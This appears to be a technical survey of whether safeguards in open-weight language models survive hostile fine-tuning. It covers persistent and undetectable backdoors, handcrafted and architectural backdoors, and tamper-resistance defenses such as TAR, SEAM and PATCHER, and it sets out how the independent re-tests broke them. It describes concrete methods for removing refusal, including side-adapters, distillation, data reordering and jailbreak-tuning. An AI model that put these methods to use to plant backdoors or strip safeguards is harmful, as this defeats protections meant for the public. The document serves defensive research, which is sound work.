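A developer who keeps training a model until a version passes a safety test may release one that passed by luck. If a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of harmful requests, it has a 13% chance of passing a 100-prompt test without a single failure (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). If the developer trains ten equally unsafe versions and tests each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 76%. To guard against this, the developer can hold back a second set of prompts and use it once, on the version they intend to release.

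## Can a mechanism be placed where gradient descent cannot change it?

In theory, it can. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that anyone can convert a neural network into one that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent never changes. Unlike replay or a penalty on change, this method needs no cooperation from the person who trains the network next. But it works only if that person runs plain gradient descent on the network exactly as they received it, and someone who wants to remove a safeguard has no reason to do so.

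### The persistence theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues call a network with weights w *persistent* for a loss ℓ if

∇ℓ(w) = 0

Gradient descent then subtracts zero from every weight, so the network stays the same however many steps it takes. The theorem starts from any network N with d layers. It states that there is a network N′ with d + 1 layers, and a size proportional to N's, that gives the same output for every input and is persistent for every loss. Building N′ takes two steps:

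1. Make three copies of N and feed the same input to all of them.
2. Add one output unit that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 if the total is at least 1.5.

The smallest example is a network with a single weight w that outputs 1 (refuse) if wx ≥ 1 and 0 (comply) otherwise. With w = 2 and x = 1, it refuses. In the converted network, all three copies output 1, the total is 3, and the network refuses too. If w in the first copy changes to −5, that copy outputs 0, but the total is still 2 and the network still refuses. No change to this one weight can affect the output, so ∂N′/∂w = 0. By the chain rule,

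∂ℓ/∂w = (∂ℓ/∂N′) × (∂N′/∂w) = 0

A heavier penalty on refusal increases only the first factor, and the second is zero, so their product is still zero. The output unit's weights are safe for a similar reason. The copies always agree, so the total is either 0 or 3, and moving the threshold from 1.5 to 1 or 2 does not change the output.

However, if w changes to −5 in two copies at once, the total falls to 1 and the network complies. The converted network is therefore easy to change, but the gradient doesn't show how, because each of its entries measures the effect of changing one weight alone.

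The copies also matter less than they seem to, because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 is flat on both sides of the jump. Even the original one-weight network therefore has a zero gradient at w = 2, and the copies only extend this to inputs that fall exactly on a threshold. Language models use mostly smooth functions and output probabilities, so a majority vote doesn't apply to them directly. Taking the median of three copies would still cancel a change to any one of them. But the median changes if all three change together, and ordinary training software would pass a gradient to at least one copy.

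The proof's claim about "every loss" is also limited to losses calculated from the network's outputs. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step regardless of the outputs. In the example, weight decay would shrink w at the same rate in all three copies. If it did not change the thresholds, all three would start complying once w fell below 1.

The theorem generalizes something Goldwasser and colleagues noticed about one of their backdoors. Part of the backdoored network checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the attacker can produce. On ordinary inputs the check always fails, so its output is constant and the gradients of its weights are zero without any copying. A safeguard can't get this protection so easily, because it has to respond to harmful requests, which anyone can write.

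### What a zero gradient protects against

Adding noise to the weights affects all three copies at once. If the noise flips each copy's answer independently with probability 0.1, the majority flips with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so three copies are more robust than one. But someone could add noise many times and keep the versions that refuse least, a slow form of training that needs no gradient. Adding noise once may have little effect on refusal even in an ordinary language model. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) describes earlier work that found a "safety basin", a region around a model's weights in which random changes leave safety intact. Fine-tuning moved the weights out of this region.

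Replacing the activation functions with smooth ones restores the gradient. Suppose each jump in the example becomes the curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the amount by which a unit's input exceeds its threshold. Each copy then outputs 0.73, the network outputs 0.67, and the gradient of the network's output with respect to w is about 0.044 in each copy. Training the network to comply would now reduce all three weights together.

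Adding new trainable parts can defeat the safeguard without changing the protected weights. A LoRA inside the three copies would also get a zero gradient, because its effect has to pass through the same jumps. But a part that runs beside the network and adds to its final output would get a nonzero gradient. If the network outputs 1 for a harmful request, the new part can learn to add −1, which cancels the safeguard's effect.

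Another route is distillation, which means training an ordinary network to imitate the protected one. The imitation would respond to fine-tuning like any other network, and whoever made it could leave the refusals out of the training data. Distilling a large language model could be expensive, but editing the weights directly costs almost nothing by comparison. Deleting two of the copies and the output unit recovers the original network, and the construction doesn't hide these parts.

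Converting a network this way would mainly hinder honest customers. A business could not teach the converted network about insurance with ordinary fine-tuning, and would need about three times as much computation to run it. A practical design would have to protect the safeguard while leaving the rest of the network trainable.

### Protecting only part of a network

A developer could place the safeguard in weights that happen to get almost no gradient from a customer's data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that this protection doesn't last, because the curvature of the new task's loss turns training towards the weights that safety depends on. For example, suppose a is a weight for the new task, b is a weight for refusal, and the new loss is −a − 2ab. At a = b = 0, the gradient is −1 for a and zero for b, so a first step with learning rate 0.1 moves a to 0.1 and leaves b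 at zero. The gradient for b is now −0.2, so the second step moves b to 0.02. This problem doesn't arise in the persistence theorem, because none of the weights move and so the gradient stays the same.

Freezing the refusal weights also prevents gradient descent from changing them, since the training program doesn't update them whatever their gradient. But the rest of the network can learn to work around them, as seems to have happened when Wei and colleagues froze safety-critical weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* cites a second study in which freezing safety-related parameters was not enough.

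Freezing whole layers has had more success. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes SPPFT, which freezes a block of middle layers that separate malicious requests from harmless ones. SPPFT largely preserved refusal where full fine-tuning destroyed it. But safety can look concentrated in certain layers and still be vulnerable to changes elsewhere, according to the same paper, which also tests layer freezing against attackers who know about the defense. Such an attacker wouldn't have to keep the layers frozen, because freezing is an instruction to the training program that anyone with the weights can leave out.

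### Weights written by hand

A developer could also write a mechanism into the weights instead of training it. Most of the evidence on whether such mechanisms last comes from backdoors in image classifiers. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that random noise never reduced the success rate of its backdoors below 98%, and that clipping the largest weights left it above 86%. The researchers had expected the backdoors to withstand noise because inserting them involved large changes to a small number of weights.

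Further training is a harder test, and the results vary widely. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) added a faint pattern to the final layers of trained classifiers. The pattern acts as a backdoor, making a classifier assign any image with a certain trigger to a class the attacker chose. They then fine-tuned those layers on a few hundred clean images for 20 epochs (passes through the data). The table shows the backdoor's success rate before and after fine-tuning, averaged over ten runs.

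| Images | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 99.5% → over 99% | 93.5% → 40.3% | 99.6% → over 99% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 75.5% → 71.1% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 95.5% → 63.6% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 75.0% → 4.9% | 60.8% → 21.9% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

The same method gave a nearly permanent backdoor in one network and a short-lived one in another, so writing weights by hand doesn't alone make them durable. Some of the averages also combine runs with very different results, especially for traffic signs. Fine-tuning quickly restored the classifiers' lost accuracy on clean images, so an owner who checked only that accuracy might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had removed the backdoor.

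In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor by strengthening a direction that the classifier already used to tell two classes apart, rather than by adding a foreign pattern. They argue that this makes the backdoor hard to remove, because the model needs that direction for ordinary classification. After they added as much noise as the model could take without losing more than 5% of its accuracy, the trigger still worked on 55% to 100% of images. In one of the 16 cases, however, the trigger already fooled the unmodified classifier 96% of the time, so little of its success there can be credited to the backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned for only five epochs, and they acknowledge that enough fine-tuning trivially removes the backdoor, since it eventually amounts to retraining the model.

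It would help to tie a safeguard to an ability that the attacker wants to keep. Refusal already depends on general abilities, but that isn't enough, because fine-tuning can disconnect refusal from the model's recognition of harm.

Compiled weights are a special case of handwritten ones. Eggen and colleagues describe work by Draguns and colleagues (2024), who compiled cryptographic functions into a language model to create a backdoor that no efficient search could trigger. Resistance to search does not mean the backdoor would survive further training. Gradient descent can change compiled weights, like any others, unless their gradients are zero.

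### Mechanisms in the architecture

A network's architecture is the fixed arrangement of operations that use its weights. Training changes the weights but not the architecture, so a mechanism built into the architecture can survive even if somebody replaces every weight.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compared three backdoors in an image classifier: one planted with poisoned data, one with handwritten weights and one in the architecture. Each worked more than 90% of the time. The researchers then reset all the weights to random values and trained the networks on a different task, recognizing faces. The first two backdoors disappeared, as expected. In the network with the architectural backdoor, the trigger still cut accuracy by a factor of eight, to the level of random guessing, and made the network label every face as Will Smith. The network's accuracy without the trigger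 was only modestly lower. A survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), reports that other architectural backdoors also kept working after full retraining.

This mechanism persisted more strongly than any other in these experiments, but it would be hard to use for refusal. A fixed operation can detect a simple visual pattern without learned weights, but no known fixed operation can recognize a request for help with a robbery in every wording and language. An architectural safeguard would therefore have to rely on trained weights to recognize such requests, and further training could change those weights so that the fixed part never received a signal.

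Training in the face experiment also put little pressure on the network to bypass the mechanism, because the new data presumably never contained the trigger. But someone training a model to stop refusing would penalize it every time the safeguard worked. With an open-weight model, they could also delete the operation from the code that defines the architecture.

### Can a mechanism be hidden instead?

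A mechanism that nobody can find may be hard to remove. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the strongest result so far on hiding one. The network's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of random numbers, which compresses n input values into m. An honest trainer picks A at random, while a dishonest one first picks a secret list z of 1s and −1s, then draws the rows of A at random from those whose dot product with z is close to zero.

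For example, let one row be (0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.4) and z be (1, −1, 1, 1). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0. The input (10, 20, 30, 40) produces 54, and so does the input plus z, (11, 19, 31, 41). The network therefore responds almost identically to both inputs, and anyone who has z can find such a partner for any input. Without z, finding any pair that close is as hard as certain lattice problems that modern cryptography relies on.

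Bogdanov and colleagues proved that no test can tell the honest and dishonest networks apart with an advantage greater than roughly √(m/n), even with unlimited computing power and a full list of the weights. This is stronger than the guarantee from Goldwasser and colleagues, which holds only against efficient tests, but it is useful only when the first layer compresses heavily, with m much smaller than n. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, n was 784 and m was 256, which gives a bound of about 0.57 and rules out very little. In separate tests with n = 100 and m = 10, the secret brought two inputs about 190 million times closer than the best of three search algorithms could. The theorem does not cover backdoors that strong, though the researchers think they may still be undetectable in practice.

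The backdoor survives training that changes only the later layers, as long as they don't magnify or shrink differences too much, because they can't recover a distinction that the first layer has lost. The first layer has to stay frozen, because independent random changes of about 0.001 to each of the 784 weights in a row would typically change the row's product with z by 0.001 × √784, or 0.028, far more than a planted value near 10⁻¹⁰. Anyone who suspected a backdoor could therefore weaken it by retraining the first layer, without finding z.

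The backdoor's best protective use is probably to prove ownership. A trainer who reveals z can show that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros, which nobody else could have arranged. The backdoor can make two inputs look alike to the model, but it gives a developer no obvious way to make the model refuse a request.

A developer also cannot hide a rule by training it in the usual way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a model can learn a trigger rule from labeled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can learn it too by repeating the attacker's training procedure. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, rules that were easy to learn produced a working backdoor that the defender could reconstruct, while rules that were hard to learn produced no working backdoor. To hide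 a rule, a developer has to use another channel, such as the weights themselves or the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, which are much easier to get for refusal than for a real backdoor.

A defender doesn't always need to find the mechanism. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a defender can sometimes remove undetectable backdoors using only the model's outputs. Suppose a model should compute f(x) = 3x, and the defender wants f(5). The defender can pick a random number such as 12, ask the model for f(17) and f(12), and subtract to get 51 − 36 = 15. If 5 is the trigger, the model never receives it. The method requires the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, and nobody has shown that answers to ordinary questions in English do.

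Goldwasser and colleagues left open in 2022 whether a backdoor could be both persistent and undetectable to someone who can read the weights. The newer results don't settle this. The backdoor from Choudhary and colleagues faded in several networks, and Eggen and colleagues object that the proof that it is undetectable compares the altered model with a noisy version of the original instead of the original. Even a mechanism with both properties would protect refusal poorly, because an adversary can see when a model refuses and train the model, or an imitation of it, until it stops refusing.

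## Can a model be trained to resist hostile fine-tuning?

Training can make a model harder to fine-tune for harmful uses, but independent tests have found much less resistance than the methods' developers first reported. The clearest gains also came with a large loss of general ability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the goal as a safeguard whose removal takes effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. Ordinary refusal training falls far short of that goal, since fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can undo it.

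### Scrambling harmful representations

Some defenses try to remove anything in the model that hostile fine-tuning could build on. Representation noising, or RepNoise, trains a model so that harmful questions and answers produce activations resembling random noise at every layer. Its developers reported that the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, according to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024).

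Circuit breaking pushes the activations for harmful inputs until they are perpendicular to the original ones. For example, the activation for a harmful request might change from (3, 0) to (0, 3), so a later layer that uses only the first number would get 0. But fine-tuning could change that layer to use the second number instead. Neither method simulates fine-tuning while it trains the model, so neither directly favors changes that are hard to reverse.

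### Simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made the attack part of the training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), looks for weights θ that minimize

λ_TR E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights that a simulated hostile fine-tune produces, and L_TR measures how dangerous the model is with those weights, averaged over several kinds of attack. L_retain measures damage to ordinary abilities, and the two λs set the balance between these losses. Unlike ordinary safety training, which scores the current model, TAR's first term scores the model after a simulated attack.

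The developer first installs an ordinary safeguard. To restrict knowledge related to biological weapons, Tamirisa and colleagues used a form of unlearning that pushes activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RepNoise does. Each TAR training step then works as follows:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps.
2. At intervals along the way, such as every fourth step, measure L_TR on a separate batch of hazardous text and calculate its gradient. Average these gradients to get g_TR.
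3. Return to the original weights and calculate g_retain. This is the gradient of a loss that rises if the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, or if its activations on that text drift from where they started.
4. Discard the copy and change the original weights by −η(λ_TR g_TR + λ_retain g_retain).

TAR repeats this 750 times. For biosecurity, λ_TR was 4 and λ_retain was 1.

The last step updates the original weights using a gradient measured at the attacked weights, which approximates the exact gradient. Suppose a network has one weight, w, which starts at 0, and the attacker wants it to be 1. If the simulated attack covers 80% of the distance, the copy ends at 0.8 + 0.2w, which is 0.8 when w is 0. Let L_TR be half the square of the copy's final weight, so that its gradient there is 0.8. The exact gradient with respect to the original weight is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, because the attack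 cancels most of any change to the starting point. TAR uses 0.8 because the exact calculation may not be feasible for a large model and both gradients have the same sign. With a step size of 0.1, the original weight moves to −0.08, and the next attack ends at 0.784 instead of 0.8.

Moving away from the attacker's target therefore gains very little. In a network with billions of weights, it is better to find a region where the attacker's training makes poor progress.

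Whether TAR finds such a region depends heavily on L_TR. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose L_TR to maximize the attacker's loss, the model learned to raise the loss sharply for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by maximizing entropy, −Σ p log p, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. The simulated attacks then eventually failed at every step. In one longer test, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, which means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of less than 0.1%.

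Booster simulates only one training step and looks for weights that are insensitive to harmful data, according to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

### Making the attack damage the model

SEAM, which *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduced, lets the attack proceed but tries to make it ruin the model. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, set out its objective, SEAM minimizes

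cos(g_harm, g_benign) − log L_harm + λL_refuse

The first term is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the losses on harmful and ordinary answers, which is −1 when the gradients point in opposite directions. The second term makes harmful answers less likely before any fine-tuning, and the third trains the model to refuse harmful requests. SEAM has no term that trains the model on ordinary answers, so the third term also has to preserve the model's usefulness. SEAM's developers chose refusals for this because they found them more effective at keeping the model's representations of harmful prompts stable.

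Under the earlier first-order approximation, one step of hostile fine-tuning changes the loss on ordinary answers by −η(g_benign · g_harm). If both gradients have length 1 and their cosine similarity is −0.9, a step size η of 0.1 raises that loss by 0.09. The attacker then has to choose between a weak attack and a damaged model. The SEAM paper reports that attackers faced this choice across a range of attacks, including several designed with the defense in mind.

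The geometry also limits SEAM's protection, because some direction lowers both losses unless the two gradients are exactly opposed. With a cosine similarity of −0.9, a step halfway between the two downhill directions would reduce the harmful loss about 22% as much as a direct attack of the same length, while improving ordinary answers equally. To first order, SEAM would therefore slow such an attacker by a factor of about 4.5. *Self-Destructive Language Model* names attacks that preserve a model's abilities as a subject for future research.

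### What TAR's developers found

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Random guessing would score 25%. They made a separate model for each of three subjects and attacked each model with 24 or 26 different fine-tuning runs, which were 500 steps long by default. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the scores after attack are averages over these runs. It compares TAR with LLMU, an unlearning method that did best after attack among the alternatives tested. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a broad exam, excluding questions related to the restricted subject.

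| Subject | No defense | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | LLMU after attack | General knowledge, no defense → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

Most of TAR's protection came from the simulated attacks. Without them, the initial unlearning lowered the biosecurity score to 27.3%, but hostile fine-tuning then raised it to 61.6%. The protection lasted well beyond the 64 steps that TAR simulated, and simulating more steps made it last longer.

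The general-knowledge scores fell by 10.6 points on average. Reducing λ_TR from 4 to 1 raised the biosecurity model's general-knowledge score from 54.7% to 62.5%, but its biosecurity score after attack also rose, from 35.2% to 39.9%.

Benign fine-tuning still worked in a limited test. Training the biosecurity model on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, but its biosecurity score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, the attacks that failed to recover hazardous knowledge also left TAR models with poor general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this a problem for the attacker, but warn that a customer whose data happened to include some restricted material could also end up with a poor model.

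TAR was less effective at preserving refusal. After five kinds of hostile fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against a model with TAR and 72.5% against ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Circuit breaking barely affected the conversation score, but jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time after hostile fine-tuning, more often than against the ordinary model. The jailbreak success rate with RepNoise was 74.5%, but that test used an older Llama model, so the figure isn't directly comparable.

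Averages are also a poor way to report resistance to an adversary who can choose the best attack. An average of 35.2% over 26 attacks could mean that every attack reached about 35%, or that 20 reached 27% and six reached 62.5%. The individual results were closer to the second pattern, since most attacks failed but some recovered much of the knowledge.

An earlier version of TAR failed against one type of two-stage attack, which brought the biosecurity score back to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of that attack to the simulations, the score after the full attack was only 29.7%. Developers can therefore repair weaknesses before release, but only if they know about them.

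### Small changes to the tests

Qi and colleagues retested the released RepNoise and TAR models and found that both defenses could fail under almost the original conditions. The code for the RepNoise tests had always presented the attack data in the same order. The researchers kept the same model, data and settings but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst result was about as harmful as for Llama-2-7B-Chat without the defense.

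TAR was just as sensitive. Its developers had reported that two fine-tuning attacks recovered no biosecurity knowledge and that a third brought accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five different data orders, and every attack exceeded 60% accuracy at least once, close to the undefended model's accuracy. The original figures fell within the range of these results, so they were reproducible, but they understated the risk. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, an adversary who tries it five times has an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵).

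Attacks on both defenses also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the original fine-tuning code with a widely used library. TAR's developers had already found that one LoRA attack largely defeated it, although they hadn't emphasized this when describing how durable the safeguard was.

Some attacks on TAR seem to have failed because TAR made the start of fine-tuning unstable, not because it had removed the knowledge. The training curves show extremely large gradients during the first few steps, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model. A small change to the training schedule prevented this disruption, and the attacker's loss then fell smoothly towards zero.

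Even without any fine-tuning, an early TAR model could answer more biosecurity questions than its test score implied. It got about 25% right in the standard format, but over 45% when the researchers put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o grade the full answers. A later version didn't have this weakness, but it often produced nonsense in response to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

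The later version's side effects also went well beyond its drop in MMLU from 65.7% to 55.0%. Its score on school math problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its score on a coding test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also complied with more harmful requests than the original model, with the rate rising from 22.2% to 32.2% on one refusal test and from 4.3% to 18.8% on another. Adding a safeguard against one kind of harm had weakened an existing safeguard against others, possibly through ordinary forgetting.

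Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defense is supposed to withstand. They compare this with the rating of burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

In the final version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this criticism and narrowed their claims. They traced the chat-format weakness to biology text accidentally included in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. They also found that the training software had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks had used data orders already used in TAR's training. After they corrected this, results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data, as Qi and colleagues had found.

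Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but in the final version of their paper they claim only hundreds. At 500 steps, they found that nearly all their attacks still failed across several data orders, a better result than any other method in their comparison achieved. They were able to patch TAR, but this is less reassuring for open-weight models because, as they acknowledge, nobody can recall the weights after release.

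### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to make such comparisons fairer by searching for the attack settings that work best against each model. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses. These defenses included TAR, circuit breaking and CRL, a later method based on circuit breaking.

The researchers attacked every model in nine ways. Two were benign fine-tuning, one updating all the weights and one using LoRA. Six were hostile fine-tuning, and the last altered the model's internal representations without changing its weights. The researchers tried 40 sets of settings for each attack on each model. They kept the result with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that reduced the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by no more than 10% of its original value.

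At least one attack on each of the 21 models produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. One version of jailbreak-tuning, which combines hostile fine-tuning with jailbreak-style prompts, gave the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. But ordinary hostile fine-tuning was almost as effective, averaging 0.82 when it changed all the weights, compared with 0.84 for that version of jailbreak-tuning.

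TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct to about 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the original. About 0.08 of the difference came from not answering in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so some of TAR's apparent safety may come from the loss of ability. TamperBench compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack, so a TAR model that scored 0.165 after an attack would still count as having kept its abilities.

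CRL preserved general ability but helped only against benign fine-tuning, where the average harmfulness score was 0.26 with it and 0.35 without it. Under hostile attacks, the average was 0.85 either way. A defense like this could still help a customer who doesn't intend any harm.

The models' original training had less consistent effects. Across the attacks, the post-trained version of Qwen3-4B had an average score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the version with only pretraining. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models usually ended up more harmful than the pretrained ones, apparently because they gave better answers to harmful requests. Post-training may therefore make a model more resistant to attack but also more useful to an attacker.

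Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. After hostile fine-tuning with LoRA, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 (higher is less safe), compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

A defense could also fail because the released version was badly trained. To check for this, Hossain and colleagues implemented seven defenses themselves and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On the two post-trained models, Booster, CRL and two others left the average harmfulness after attack within 0.04 of the undefended score. Another two reduced the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 0.38–0.46 to less than 0.10, yet average harmfulness was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but didn't help the other two models.

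The defenses did better against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. Hossain and colleagues searched for the best settings for Booster and a version of TAR against this attack, then searched again for attack settings that would defeat the defended models. Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The version of TAR cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model still scored at least 0.82.

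Booster could therefore be useful to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, since the company can limit the number of steps and screen out most harmful data. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on either restriction. Because the results differed between Qwen and Llama, a company would also have to test Booster on its own model first.

### Larger simulated attacks

If TAR fails against attacks longer than its simulations, an obvious improvement is to simulate longer ones. But this quickly takes a lot of compute, because TAR runs a new attack for every defensive step. In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* introduced PATCHER, which avoids much of that compute by using each simulated attack many times.

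PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model to minimize

αL_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the loss on harmful requests paired with safe answers, and α is 0.5 in the main tests. The model thus learns to answer safely both with its current weights and after somebody adds δ to them. PATCHER keeps the same δ for 1,000 defensive steps before it simulates another attack, and repeats the whole process 15 times. That takes 4,500 simulated attack steps in total. A new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defensive steps would take 4.5 million.

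The drawback is that δ goes out of date as the defended weights change. In one test, the attack success rate after hostile fine-tuning was 8.8% when PATCHER replaced δ every 200 steps and 18.2% when it replaced δ every 1,000 steps.

PATCHER's developers ran most of their tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. They gave it basic instruction training, added each defense, and then fine-tuned all its weights for 2,000 steps on data that was one-fifth harmful. They repeated this with harmful examples from three sources, of which PATCHER's simulations had used only the first. The table shows attack success rates on one set of harmful requests, averaged over five runs.

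| Defense | BeaverTails (used in simulations) | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER's advantage was large when the attacker used familiar data, but it almost disappeared with the least favorable data source and shrank as the attacker's dataset grew. An adversary can choose both the source and the size, so the last column is the better guide to the worst case. TAR did much worse than ordinary safety training, which suggests that this version of TAR was poorly suited to the small model. The comparison is therefore probably a poor measure of how far PATCHER improves on TAR at its best.

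Unlike TAR in the earlier re-tests, PATCHER didn't ruin the model's math ability. After fine-tuning on data that included math problems, the model was about as accurate as one with ordinary safety training. Training with PATCHER took only 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times when the simulated attacks and the defense ran in parallel. PATCHER also made the model more resistant to jailbreak prompts.

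The developers also derived a bound on how far PATCHER's approximate gradient can differ from the exact one. For a small learning rate η, and ignoring smaller terms, the relative error σ satisfies

σ ≤ η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)]

Here T_train and T_test are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, M₋ and M₊ are upper bounds on the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G is an upper bound on the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. If the real attack takes 2,000 steps, lengthening the simulation from 300 steps to 2,000 removes the second term but leaves the first, which grows with the length of the real attack.

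This bound doesn't guarantee that PATCHER will work against longer attacks, though it may still work because the actual error could be much smaller. In experiments, protection improved quickly as the simulated attacks grew from 50 to 300 steps, then leveled off. The developers think differences between the simulated and real data become the main problem at that point.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that most earlier defenses aim to preserve refusal or safety in general. It instead studies whether a developer can stop a released model from learning one chosen capability, even from clean data it has never seen, while keeping the model useful for other purposes.

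### How much resistance have independent tests confirmed?

Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defenses withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in tests by outside researchers. Papers that introduce defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a training step can use many examples. At 64 examples per step, 500 steps use 32,000 examples, but at four per step they use only 2,000. TAR's drop from 5,000 steps to hundreds is a real reduction, though, because both figures are in steps. The estimate is based on studies published up to 2025, so it doesn't cover PATCHER.

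Several hundred steps of fine-tuning are a small obstacle in practice, since even thousands may take only minutes. Casper and colleagues add that defenses that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Kuo and colleagues found that safeguards built against fine-tuning can also fail against attacks that need no training.

Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to improve on this, including simulating a wider variety of attacks, running the defensive training for much longer, and starting it during pretraining. They also say that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove deeply with any method applied after pretraining.

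## How far can hostile fine-tuning be slowed?

A developer can make ordinary fine-tuning fail almost completely, but someone who knows how the defense works can usually get fine-tuning to work again with modest effort. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built one of the strongest such defenses and then showed, with a proof, how to undo it. Their defense changes how a model's weights respond to training without changing the model's outputs.

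### A network with two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If both weights and the input are 1, the output is 1. Somebody who wants an output of 2 trains the network with the loss ½(ab − 2)². The gradient is −1 for each weight, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises both weights to 1.1 and the output to 1.21.

Suppose the developer had first multiplied a by 100 and divided b by 100. This is a reparameterization, because 100 × 0.01 is still 1 and the network gives the same output for every input. But the gradients are now −0.01 for a and −100 for b. The same training step moves b from 0.01 to 10.01 and the output to about 1,001, so the loss rises from 0.5 to almost 500,000.

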